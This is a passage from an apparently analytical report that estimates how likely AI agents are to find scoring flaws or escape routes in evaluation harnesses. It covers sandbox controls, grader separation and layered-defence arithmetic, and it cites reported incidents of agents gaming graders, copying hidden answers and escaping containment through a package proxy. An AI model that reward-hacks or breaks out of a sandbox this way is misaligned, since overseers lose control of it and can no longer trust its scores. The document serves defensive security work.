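
Network isolation almost stopped the attacks. Agents failed 162 more checks with isolation on, but 161 of these concerned steps that needed the network. On checks of local code, agents passed 437 of 480 without isolation and 436 with it. Isolation should therefore cause almost no additional failures in an evaluation whose tasks need no network.

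Restricting file paths halved the attack success rate on average, but no product's result was close to that average. The rate fell from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code, and barely changed in Qwen Code. Settings with similar names evidently cover different operations in different products, so an operator relying on such a setting has to test it in the product the harness uses.

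Zhu and colleagues tested each control on its own two to four tasks, with different attacks, so the better figures for a list of forbidden commands don't show that it works better than a list of permitted ones. A list of forbidden commands does well when the attack uses one of them. A list of permitted commands should cover more attacks, but only if none of the permitted programs can do the same damage as a forbidden one.

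The filter for planted instructions had little effect in the one product where the researchers could switch it on and off. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, got a similar result from 23 simple probes of Claude Code and Codex. A commercial content filter left both products' scores unchanged on the nine probes that tested it, and it interfered with another control by flagging a security scanner as an attack. An operating-system sandbox raised the score on its six probes from 58% to 100% in Claude Code and from 50% to 83% in Codex. Six probes are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but they show that the sandbox worked at a basic level.

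A control only helps when it is on. Across 40 products, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 implementations of ten mechanisms, of which 109 were off until the user enabled them. Those 109 include 26 implementations of automatic approval, which is safer off. Excluding automatic approval, 83 of 175 protections (47%) were off by default.

The main limit on these results is that the agents were victims of an attack and weren't trying to break out themselves. An agent deceived by a planted instruction may give up when a control blocks its first attempt, whereas an agent trying to leave its sandbox may look for another route. The reductions are therefore probably larger than an operator would see against a determined agent. Network isolation should work better against such an agent than lists of commands, since it doesn't depend on which command the agent tries.

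### Taking the grader out of the agent's reach

The closest evidence on scoring flaws comes from Wang and colleagues, who tried to repair the ten benchmarks they had broken. For each benchmark, they gave a coding agent the working exploit and the list of flaws and had it write patches. The original exploits then stopped working on almost all of the benchmarks, so anyone who had tested only those exploits would have concluded that the patches had succeeded.

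The researchers then ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks. The hack rate fell by more than half on only four of them.

| Benchmark | Hack rate in the second audit | Is the grader separate from the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6% | Not classified |
| OSWorld | 8% | Yes |
| AgentBench | 15% | Partly |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | Partly |
| NetArena | 69% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | No |
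| SkillsBench | 90% | No |
| Terminal-Bench | 95% | No |
| MLE-bench | 99% | Yes |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | No |

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was the source of the data the grader reads. Patches usually worked when a different container, process or user account produced the data, and usually failed when the agent's own environment did. An agent with full control of its environment can change a patch there, because the patch is just another file or program. Moving the grader out of that environment removes this ability.

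MLE-bench is an exception. Its patch moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but the agent could still reconstruct them from public data over an open network connection. Separation protects the grading, but a harness also needs to keep the agent from recovering the answers in other ways.

The evidence for separation is weaker than it appears in the table, because there are only ten benchmarks and Wang and colleagues explained the pattern after seeing the results. They also list AgentBench and OSWorld both as benchmarks where patches held because of separation and as benchmarks where patches failed because of a shared environment. Both can be true of different parts of a benchmark, but this overlap makes the rule harder to test.

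They also credit SWE-bench Pro's stronger isolation for its lower hack rate, 23% against 80% for SWE-bench Verified. The patched version of Pro makes the working files read-only, sends results to a separate location, closes the network and interprets the results outside the container. However, most of that gap comes from the mix of programming languages. The exploit worked on none of the 465 tasks, out of 731, that come from non-Python projects, largely because it targeted Python's test software. On the other 266 tasks, the hack rate was 64%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 80% because SWE-bench Verified consists of Python projects.

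Some smaller repairs also held up. Graders became safer when they read an agent's answer as data instead of running it as code, and when they counted a missing or broken result as a failure. Patches that blocked a list of known bad files, or files below a certain size, did not hold up. The researchers think such local repairs last only once the grader is separate.

Wang and colleagues then put the four benchmarks with the lowest hack rates through three rounds of auditing and patching. All four ended with hack rates below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. The researchers chose these four for having responded to the first patch, so the results don't show what three rounds would achieve on the other six.

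Zero means only that the same auditor found nothing in its last audit. If that audit counts as a single trial, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another audit would find a flaw is 95%, since 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The true chance is probably much lower, because each audit involves many attempts. But Claude Code did both the auditing and the repairs, so it may have left flaws that it also couldn't find. An audit by a different or stronger model would be a better test.

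A patch can also make a grader reject honest work. One patch to SWE-bench Verified refuses any submission that changes certain configuration files, although a real bug fix might need to change one. After each patch, operators should run known correct solutions as well as known exploits, because a grader that rejects every submission would also have a hack rate of zero.

### Smaller interfaces and stronger isolation

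For containment, the most important shared component is usually the kernel, because a flaw there can let an agent out of an ordinary container. One response is to remove the parts of the kernel that the tasks don't need. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which this removed 50% to 85% of the kernel's attack surface. They also cite a vendor's report that a language model helped remove a fifth of the code that an attacker could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote login program.

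Both figures measure reachable code, and the number of flaws could fall by less. When Google made BoringSSL from OpenSSL, it removed 70% of the code but only 41% of the vulnerabilities.

Google's payments for kernel exploits provide some evidence about which code to remove. Google raised its maximum reward from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,000 by August 2022, then reviewed 42 submissions (Google, 2023). Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* reports that 60% of submissions involved io_uring, a part of the kernel that handles input and output requests, and that Google had paid about $1 million for those submissions. If the percentage applies to all 42, about 25 of them involved io_uring.

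Google responded by disabling io_uring in ChromeOS and blocking Android apps from using it. Turning it off would have stopped up to 60% of the submitted exploits. That figure is an upper limit on the benefit because researchers looking for a reward choose the easiest route, and some of those who used io_uring would probably have found another. One test kernel in Google's current reward programme disables both io_uring and nftables, a component that filters network traffic. The lasting effect remains unknown without a count of exploits before and after the change, with similar effort from researchers in both periods.

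Stronger isolation puts another barrier between the agent and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor handles most of a container's requests in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Amazon's Firecracker gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. In both cases, a flaw in the kernel the agent uses should no longer be enough to reach the host. This is a good reason to use them for capable agents, but it doesn't establish how much to reduce an estimate.

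The best result that Lbath and colleagues found for compartmentalisation comes from web browsers. Chrome's Site Isolation runs each website in its own process, so that a malicious site cannot easily read data from another. It covers 94 bugs reported from 2014 to 2018, and reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. If the two counts span equal periods and the rate of reports had not changed, the chance of two or fewer of the 11 reports falling in the later period would be about 3%. The drop is therefore probably real, although it might partly reflect researchers losing interest in bugs that no longer worked.

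A smaller kernel or a virtual machine helps against vulnerabilities in the isolation software, but neither would have closed the open network at Irregular. An estimate for a harness that uses either one should therefore include fewer of those vulnerabilities but the same number of misconfigurations.

### Fuzzing, review and bug bounties

The most familiar security practices find flaws, but there is little evidence that they leave a product with fewer exploitable ones. Whether they do depends on how many flaws remain and whether anyone fixes the ones they find.

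Fuzzing illustrates the second problem. Lbath and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source projects, had found 23,907 bugs by 2021, and the projects had fixed 71% of them within 90 days. Syzbot, which does the same for the Linux kernel, found 8,387 bugs, but developers fixed only 26% of them within 90 days. Both services run automatically and find thousands of bugs, so the gap probably has more to do with the projects receiving the reports than with the fuzzers. Neither figure measures the size of fuzzing's effect, because that would require a comparison with similar software that nobody fuzzed.

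Ozment and Schechter found that vulnerability discoveries in OpenBSD's heavily audited code declined slowly over time. This is the closest thing to a long-term measurement of code review's effect, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the audits from that of ordinary bug reports and ageing code.

Bug bounties, such as Google's kernel programme, produce a list of flaws and prices but not a count of the attacks they prevented. Many reports also don't lead to fixes. By June 2025, the automated system XBOW had submitted 1,060 reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, and 130 had led to fixes. Two bounty programmes now require proof with each report, which may help maintainers, but the effect hasn't been measured yet.

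Scanning one's own code with AI has a moderate grade because three vendors shipped many times more fixes after adopting it. As with Firefox, the measure is fixes shipped, which is still better evidence than a list of alerts because vendors seldom ship fixes for flaws that don't exist.

A fix may also be incomplete. In a 2017 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, Li and Paxson found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability. If an operator fixes 12 flaws and each fix has an independent 7% chance of being incomplete, the expected number that remain is 0.84, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.93¹², or 58%. An estimate of the remaining flaws should therefore subtract less than one flaw for each fix. The 7% may be too low for a harness, because researchers can count only the failures that somebody noticed.

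The rate may also differ for patches that language models write. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one AI-assisted programme after human review, but a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities on a benchmark. BenchJack's second audits were a much harsher test than either, because an attacker looked for a way past each repair. Operators can test their own fixes the same way, by having someone attack the repaired component instead of just replaying the old exploit.

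### The arithmetic of layered defences

No single practice removes every flaw, so engineers combine several. Suppose a sandbox has two layers, such as a container and a firewall, and each fails to stop 10% of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts. A third such layer would reduce this to 0.1%.

Android's one Rust vulnerability shows how well this can work. The flaw was in an image library, in code where Rust lets programmers do things the compiler can't check. According to Vander Stoep, Android's memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with protected gaps, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit. A mistake in the library could not weaken the allocator, so the two layers, Rust's checks and the allocator, were close to independent.

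The layers of a harness often don't fail independently. The chance that two layers both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. If the first layer fails 10% of the time, and the second fails in 50% of those cases rather than 10%, both fail 5% of the time rather than 1%.

A shared misconfiguration has this effect. Suppose one settings file controls both the container's network access and the firewall, and a mistake in it opens both. Let s be the chance of such a mistake and q the chance that a layer fails for reasons of its own. With k layers, the chance that all of them fail is

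s + (1 − s) × qᵏ

The next table keeps each layer's total failure rate at 10% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared mistake.

| Chance of the shared mistake | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a 5% chance of a shared mistake, the second layer cuts the failure rate only from 10% to 5.3%, and the third adds almost nothing, because no number of layers can bring the rate below the chance of a shared mistake. If every failure comes from the shared mistake, extra layers are useless. An operator in this position gains more by giving the firewall its own settings, managed by a different person, than by adding a third layer.

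A mistake in the settings lasts until somebody corrects it, so it can affect every run. A layer that fails at random in 1% of attempts leaves most runs safe, but if there is a 1% chance that the network is open for the whole evaluation, there is a 1% chance that no run is safe.

Sandbox layers can also fail together because the people or models that built them make the same errors. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which researchers combined three versions of a program, all written by language models, and got 43% of the improvement that independent versions would have given. Two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would fail together 1% of the time. With only 43% of that improvement, they would fail together about 6% of the time. This is a rough guide, since sandbox layers may differ more than three versions of the same program do, but it is a reason not to have one model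 write both layers.

Layers can also fail together because they face the same attacker. An agent skilled enough to defeat one layer is more likely than average to defeat the next, even if the layers share no code or settings. Combining failure rates that were measured separately over a mix of weak and strong agents will therefore underestimate how often the strongest agent defeats all the layers.

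An operator can measure part of this directly by deliberately opening one layer in a safe test environment and checking whether the next one still holds. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates is reasonable only if the second layer fails about as often in this test as it does with the first in place.

### Sensible practices without an effect size

Several widely recommended practices have no published figure for their effect on flaws or escapes. Lbath and colleagues found only practitioners' advice in favour of least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) and only government guidance in favour of isolating systems that nobody can patch. Some developers check the identity of people who want to use models with strong hacking skills, but there is no measurement of how this affects misuse either.

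Wang and colleagues offer a 30-question checklist for hardening graders, which covers isolation, input handling, scoring and permissions. The easiest test on it is to run an agent that submits an empty answer to every task. Any task on which this agent earns credit has a scoring flaw. The questions are based on flaws in real benchmarks, but nobody has yet compared benchmarks built with and without the checklist.

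OpenAI's rules of November 2026 belong in the same category. They require the company to train its most capable models without live internet access and to have its strongest models continually test the containment. Zhu and colleagues' results for network isolation give the first rule some indirect support. However, the agents in the July incident also had no direct internet access, and they got out through a package proxy. The first rule's effect will depend on how many such intermediaries remain and what they can reach.

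One advantage of continual testing is that the auditor is as capable as the agents the sandbox has to hold. Continual testing also repeats the search whenever the model or the settings change, which a single audit can't do. To show how much the practice helps, OpenAI would have to publish how many escape routes the tests found, how much effort that took, and how often agents escaped afterwards.

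## A worked estimate for one harness

In this example, a laboratory uses a hypothetical harness to run coding tasks in containers that share the host's kernel. The harness gets software through a package proxy and runs the grader in a separate container. The laboratory's engineers wrote 20,000 lines of the code, and other people wrote the rest. The estimate starts with the engineers' code because the published densities are most useful there.

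### The laboratory's own code

The earlier range for new harness code was 0.1 to 1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Lowering the bottom end to 0.05, about Firefox's recorded density, allows for unusually clean code. The 20,000 lines then contain 1 to 20 vulnerabilities. If the agent can reach 30% of the code and vulnerabilities are spread evenly, it can reach 0.3 to 6 of them.

The Poisson distribution, which describes random and independent events, turns an average into a chance. If the average number of exposed vulnerabilities is m, the chance of at least one is

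P = 1 − e^(−m)

Suppose an audit then finds 70% of the exposed vulnerabilities and the engineers fix all the ones it finds. The middle column of the table uses a density of 0.2, close to the geometric mean of the two ends.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities per thousand lines | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities in 20,000 lines | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Exposed to the agent | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6 |
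| Chance of at least one exposed | 26% | 70% | 99.8% |
| Exposed after the audit | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one after the audit | 9% | 30% | 83% |

Flaws are not fully independent, since a programmer who makes a mistake once may repeat it in several places. For the same average number of flaws, this clustering lowers the chance that a harness has at least one. Uncertainty about the density has a similar effect. If half of all such harnesses were at the low end of the density range and half at the high end, the average number of flaws left after the audit would be 0.945, and the formula would give a 61% chance of at least one. But the actual share of harnesses with at least one would be 46%, the average of 9% at the low end and 83% at the high end. An analyst should therefore calculate the chance for each density first and then average the results.

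Recent figures for Python code support keeping the low end. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bug-finding by coding agents, draws 1,544 bugs from 18 months of fixes to ten Python projects with 625,100 lines in total. At that rate, 20,000 lines would contain about 49 bugs. If 0.56% to 2.32% of them were vulnerabilities, as in the programs Malaiya lists, there would be 0.3 to 1.1 vulnerabilities. This estimate is probably too low, because 18 months of fixes leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. The rate also varied widely between projects, from 0.3 to 10 bugs per thousand lines.

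The assumption that an audit finds 70% of flaws is harder to defend. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) tested their own automated auditor and another, BenchJack, on three benchmarks where human reviewers had already identified how agents cheated. On Terminal-Bench 3, the most varied of the three, five passes of their tool recovered 77% of the complete exploits, and five passes of BenchJack recovered 23%. A single pass averaged 66% for their tool and 19% for BenchJack. On ClawsBench, whose twelve tasks are variants of one environment, five passes recovered 100% with their tool and 94% with BenchJack.

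So 70% is reasonable for repeated audits with a good tool and optimistic for one pass with a general scanner. Even the better figures cover only routes that agents had already used, and they measure scoring flaws rather than vulnerabilities in code. Comparing an auditor's findings with a project's past fixes would not show whether 70% is right either, because coding agents "find different bugs than maintainers fix", in the words of *PROBE*'s title.

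### The size of real harnesses

Twenty thousand lines is small for a general-purpose harness. HELM, an open-source harness from Stanford, has about 122,000 lines according to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025). With the other assumptions unchanged, a harness of that size would have 2.2 exposed vulnerabilities after the audit instead of 0.36. The agent could probably reach a smaller share of the code, though, because a general-purpose harness includes code for many evaluations the agent never takes.

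The figure is more realistic for a laboratory that builds on an existing framework. AISI's open-source framework, Inspect, is a common choice, and one of METR's staff told AISI that METR had built its own evaluation platform on it. The framework then counts as third-party code, as do its dependencies. Depscope's *inspect-ai* lists 105 dependencies for Inspect, including the web framework FastAPI. *LoLBench* (2026) reports 52,500 lines for FastAPI alone, more than two and a half times the laboratory's own code.

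The laboratory's part could also be much smaller. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one that runs its whole loop in roughly 100 lines. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Those lines cover only the code that drives the model, and an evaluation also needs a sandbox and a grader.

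### From exposed to usable

An agent can use only some of the vulnerabilities exposed to it, and that share is the factor e from the estimate based on lines of code.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's test on the gateway program Conduit gives a rough idea of the share of flaws an agent would exploit. On average, one run of the small model Gemma found 8% of the 265 known root causes, and one run of GLM-5.3 found 46%. Rounded, these give 10% for a weaker agent and 50% for a stronger one. Both figures are too high because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, but an agent will find more flaws over many runs than in one.

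With 0.36 exposed vulnerabilities left, the weaker agent can use 0.036 on average and the stronger one 0.18. The chance that at least one is usable is 4% for the weaker agent and 16% for the stronger. Both percentages may be too high if the auditor resembles the agent, because the two would then tend to find the same flaws.

The factor differs between kinds of flaw. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes 18 escape scenarios, from simple misconfigurations to multi-step kernel exploits. Advanced models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations when told to try. The largest models also solved some intermediate scenarios, but none solved the hardest, which AISI thought would take an experienced professional one to two hours. These results are a lower bound on what current agents can do, since OpenAI's agents took over a virtual machine and a host in July. Every successful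 escape in AISI's test also used an already published vulnerability, so the test can't be used to estimate e for unknown flaws.

The time limit matters too. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents typically made their first attempt 60% of the way through a run and first succeeded at 76%. An agent with a much shorter limit might never get that far.

### Adding the rest of the harness

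Third-party code, design errors and misconfigurations each need their own term. The next table adds these terms to the middle estimate for the laboratory's own code.

| Source of flaws | Expected number exposed | Usable by the weaker agent | Usable by the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own code, after the audit | 0.36 | 10%, or 0.04 | 50%, or 0.18 |
| Dependencies and operating system | 5 | 1%, or 0.05 | 10%, or 0.50 |
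| Design errors | 0.5 | 20%, or 0.10 | 80%, or 0.40 |
| Misconfigurations | 0.2 | 50%, or 0.10 | 90%, or 0.18 |
| Total | 6.06 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Chance of at least one | | 25% | 72% |

The term for dependencies and the operating system assumes that the agent can reach 500,000 lines of third-party code with 0.01 unfixed vulnerabilities per thousand lines. That density is a twentieth of the one for the laboratory's code, because other people have searched these components for years, but nobody has measured it. Inspect's listing shows no known vulnerabilities, but an empty record is no better evidence here than it was for BoringSSL. The values of e are also guesses, set low because the remaining flaws in well-searched code should be hard to find.

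The estimate for design errors rests on slightly more evidence. Of the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues patched three times, two still had scoring flaws, so a harness that has been through similar work might have about 0.5 design errors. The sample is small, and the first patch had worked well on those four.

The misconfiguration term is an assumed one in five chance that some setting leaves a way out. Six of the eight containment incidents described earlier came from a misconfigured network, but nobody knows how many harnesses had their networks set up correctly, so we can't calculate a rate. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that users had reported for 57 harnesses, including Inspect and HELM, and attributed 7.0% to configuration errors. That is about 20 per harness, which shows that settings often fail to take effect. We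 can't get the missing rate from these reports, because users report settings that stop their work, and an open network doesn't.

Only the first of the four terms is based on measured densities, and it contributes just 14% of the stronger agent's total. However, AISI's results support the high values of e for misconfigurations.

### Which inputs matter most

The estimate for the laboratory's own code is a product, so doubling any input doubles the result. The density therefore matters most, because it has the widest relative range, varying by a factor of 20 from 0.05 to 1.

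The full estimate is a sum, so each input affects it only through its own term. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the stronger agent, starting from 1.26 usable flaws and a 72% chance of at least one.

| Input | Range | Usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party vulnerabilities per thousand lines | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.8 to 5.8 | 56% to 99.7% |
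| Agent | Weaker to stronger | 0.3 to 1.3 | 25% to 72% |
| Design errors | 0.1 to 2 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 61% to 91% |
| Size of own code | 10,000 to 122,000 lines | 1.2 to 2.2 | 69% to 89% |
| Own vulnerabilities per thousand lines | 0.05 to 1 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 68% to 86% |
| Audit coverage | 90% to 20% | 1.1 to 1.6 | 68% to 79% |
| Misconfigurations | 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 68% to 78% |
| Share of own code within reach | 10% to 60% | 1.1 to 1.4 | 68% to 76% |

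The density of third-party flaws affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Its high end implies five usable third-party flaws, about as many as OpenAI's agents exploited, although those agents had many runs. Its effect is large partly because its range spans a factor of 100, and that range is a judgement about how little anyone knows.

The choice of agent has the largest effect on the chance of at least one flaw. The quality of the laboratory's own code matters little. Removing every vulnerability from it would lower the chance only from 72% to 66%.

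Some inputs also tend to change together. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, reports that long, open-ended tasks widen the attack surface. A longer task would raise both the share of code the agent can reach and its chance of exploiting the flaws it finds. Changing one input at a time leaves out these combined effects, so the true range is wider than the range in any row of the table.

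### Why BenchJack reported 22 flaws per benchmark

BenchJack's average of about 22 flaws per benchmark is far higher than 1.26, but the two numbers count different things. For the same reason, it is a coincidence that BenchJack's average agrees with the top of the density range, since 22 flaws in 20,000 lines would be 1.1 per thousand.

BenchJack looks mainly for scoring flaws, which the densities largely leave out. Many of those flaws are in the files of individual tasks, outside the harness's 20,000 lines. BenchJack also audited the benchmarks before anyone had fixed them, whereas the estimate is for a harness after an audit. These differences tend to raise BenchJack's total relative to the estimate. However, its total leaves out unknown vulnerabilities in the kernel or a package proxy, because BenchJack read only the benchmarks' own code and settings.

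Most of the 22 are also unconfirmed. When Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack without its exploit stage on their three benchmarks, most of its findings were too vague to match to a specific way of getting a false score. If the same were true of the original ten benchmarks, fewer than 11 of the 22 would be specific enough to count.

The nearest equivalent in the estimate is the figure of 0.5 design errors. A fair comparison would use the unpatched harness, include only confirmed flaws in shared code, and count flaws that a single change would fix as one.

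### Whether a count is the right target

A critic could object to counting flaws at all, because one flaw in a shared grader can do more damage than forty in separate tasks. A harness with fewer flaws can easily be worse. Severity can also depend on which flaws occur together. Zheng and colleagues found 110 cases in which an agent entered through one weakness and got its score through another, and in 106 of them the two weaknesses were of different kinds. For example, control over a trusted file led to a false score because the grader read that file.

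The objection is right that a bare count is a poor measure of harm. But the number still affects the chance that at least one serious flaw is present. If a share s of the usable flaws are serious, meaning that they affect every task or let the agent out, that chance is

P = 1 − e^(−s × U)

where U is the expected number of usable flaws. With U at 1.26 and half of them serious, the chance is 47%. A harness with ten times as many usable flaws, of which only one in twenty is serious, has exactly the same chance. Neither the count nor the severity is enough without the other. Weaknesses that work only in combination fit into this as well, because the counting rule treats each such chain as one flaw.

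Once the expected number of serious usable flaws in a harness reaches about five, the chance of at least one is over 99%, so whether the number is five or fifty makes no practical difference to today's risk. It still matters for repair, because an operator with fifty flaws would do better to redesign the harness than to fix them one by one.

### Running, hardening or postponing

When making a decision, the operator should separate false scores from escapes, because only false scores can be corrected afterwards. Suppose for simplicity that the design errors are all scoring flaws and the other three terms cover only containment flaws. Then there is a 33% chance that the stronger agent can use a scoring flaw and a 58% chance that it can use a containment flaw to escape.

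The operator could accept the first risk and check the runs. Zheng and colleagues describe a task whose hidden answers were available online. One agent solved it from the data provided and another copied the answers, and both got full marks. Their tool can tell such runs apart because it records what happens in the infrastructure during a run. It flagged 50 of 60 replayed exploits, reached no verdict on eight and wrongly reported that two had not used the flaw, though it certified none as free of problems. It also wrongly flagged three of 50 honest runs on flawed tasks. A detector given only the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

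A full check costs $5 to $10 per run, or $2,500 to $5,000 for 500 runs. It also adds 34,000 lines of code, which would contain about seven vulnerabilities at the middle density, compared with four in the laboratory's own code. A bug in the wrong place could cause the check to certify a false score.

Checking runs afterwards doesn't undo an escape, so the operator has to deal with containment flaws beforehand. Suppose the laboratory installs all packages in advance, removes the proxy, runs each container in its own virtual machine, and tests from inside that the network is closed. Assume these measures remove four fifths of the usable third-party flaws and three quarters of the misconfigurations. Nobody has measured these reductions against an agent actively trying to escape.

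| Chance of a usable way out | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness as it stands | 17% | 58% |
| Harness after hardening | 7% | 28% |

If the laboratory's limit is 20%, it can run the weaker agent now but should postpone evaluating the stronger one, because hardening alone is not enough. If the limit is 10%, it should harden the harness before running even the weaker agent.

The limit should depend on how much damage an escape could do. If hardening costs $50,000, it pays for itself with the stronger agent once the expected damage from an agent that has a way out exceeds about $167,000. The expected damage must account for the chance that the agent never tries to leave. For the weaker agent, the threshold is about $500,000, because hardening removes less risk.

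The right kind of hardening also depends on which risk the operator wants to reduce. Zheng and colleagues worked out which of the recorded scoring exploits each isolation measure would have prevented. Moving the grader to a separate environment would have protected 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks in four of their seven categories, while blocking outbound network traffic would have protected only about 2% in the categories it affected. For containment, though, the network block is among the most useful measures. The hypothetical laboratory has already separated its grader, so its remaining scoring flaws are more likely to come from graders that treat a crash as a pass or accept work that doesn't meet the task's purpose, and none of the isolation measures would have prevented either problem.

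An operator using somebody else's evaluation can start with a check that takes less work. SkillsMP's *Security Audit*, a set of instructions for a coding agent, covers malicious code that would run on the host, weak sandbox settings, exposed credentials and risky dependencies. Any of these problems could justify a delay, whatever the estimate is.

Postponing is most useful if the laboratory spends the time measuring a quantity it has only guessed. The third-party density is the obvious candidate, because varying it alone across its range moves the stronger agent's chance of having a way out from 34% to 99.5%. AISI ran its escape tests in containers inside a hardened virtual machine, which would still confine an agent that broke out of its container. The laboratory could put a copy of its harness inside a similar outer layer, tell the agent to escape, and record how often it succeeds and by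 which route. AISI discovered one such route by accident while building its benchmark, when a model escaped in a way the designers had not intended.
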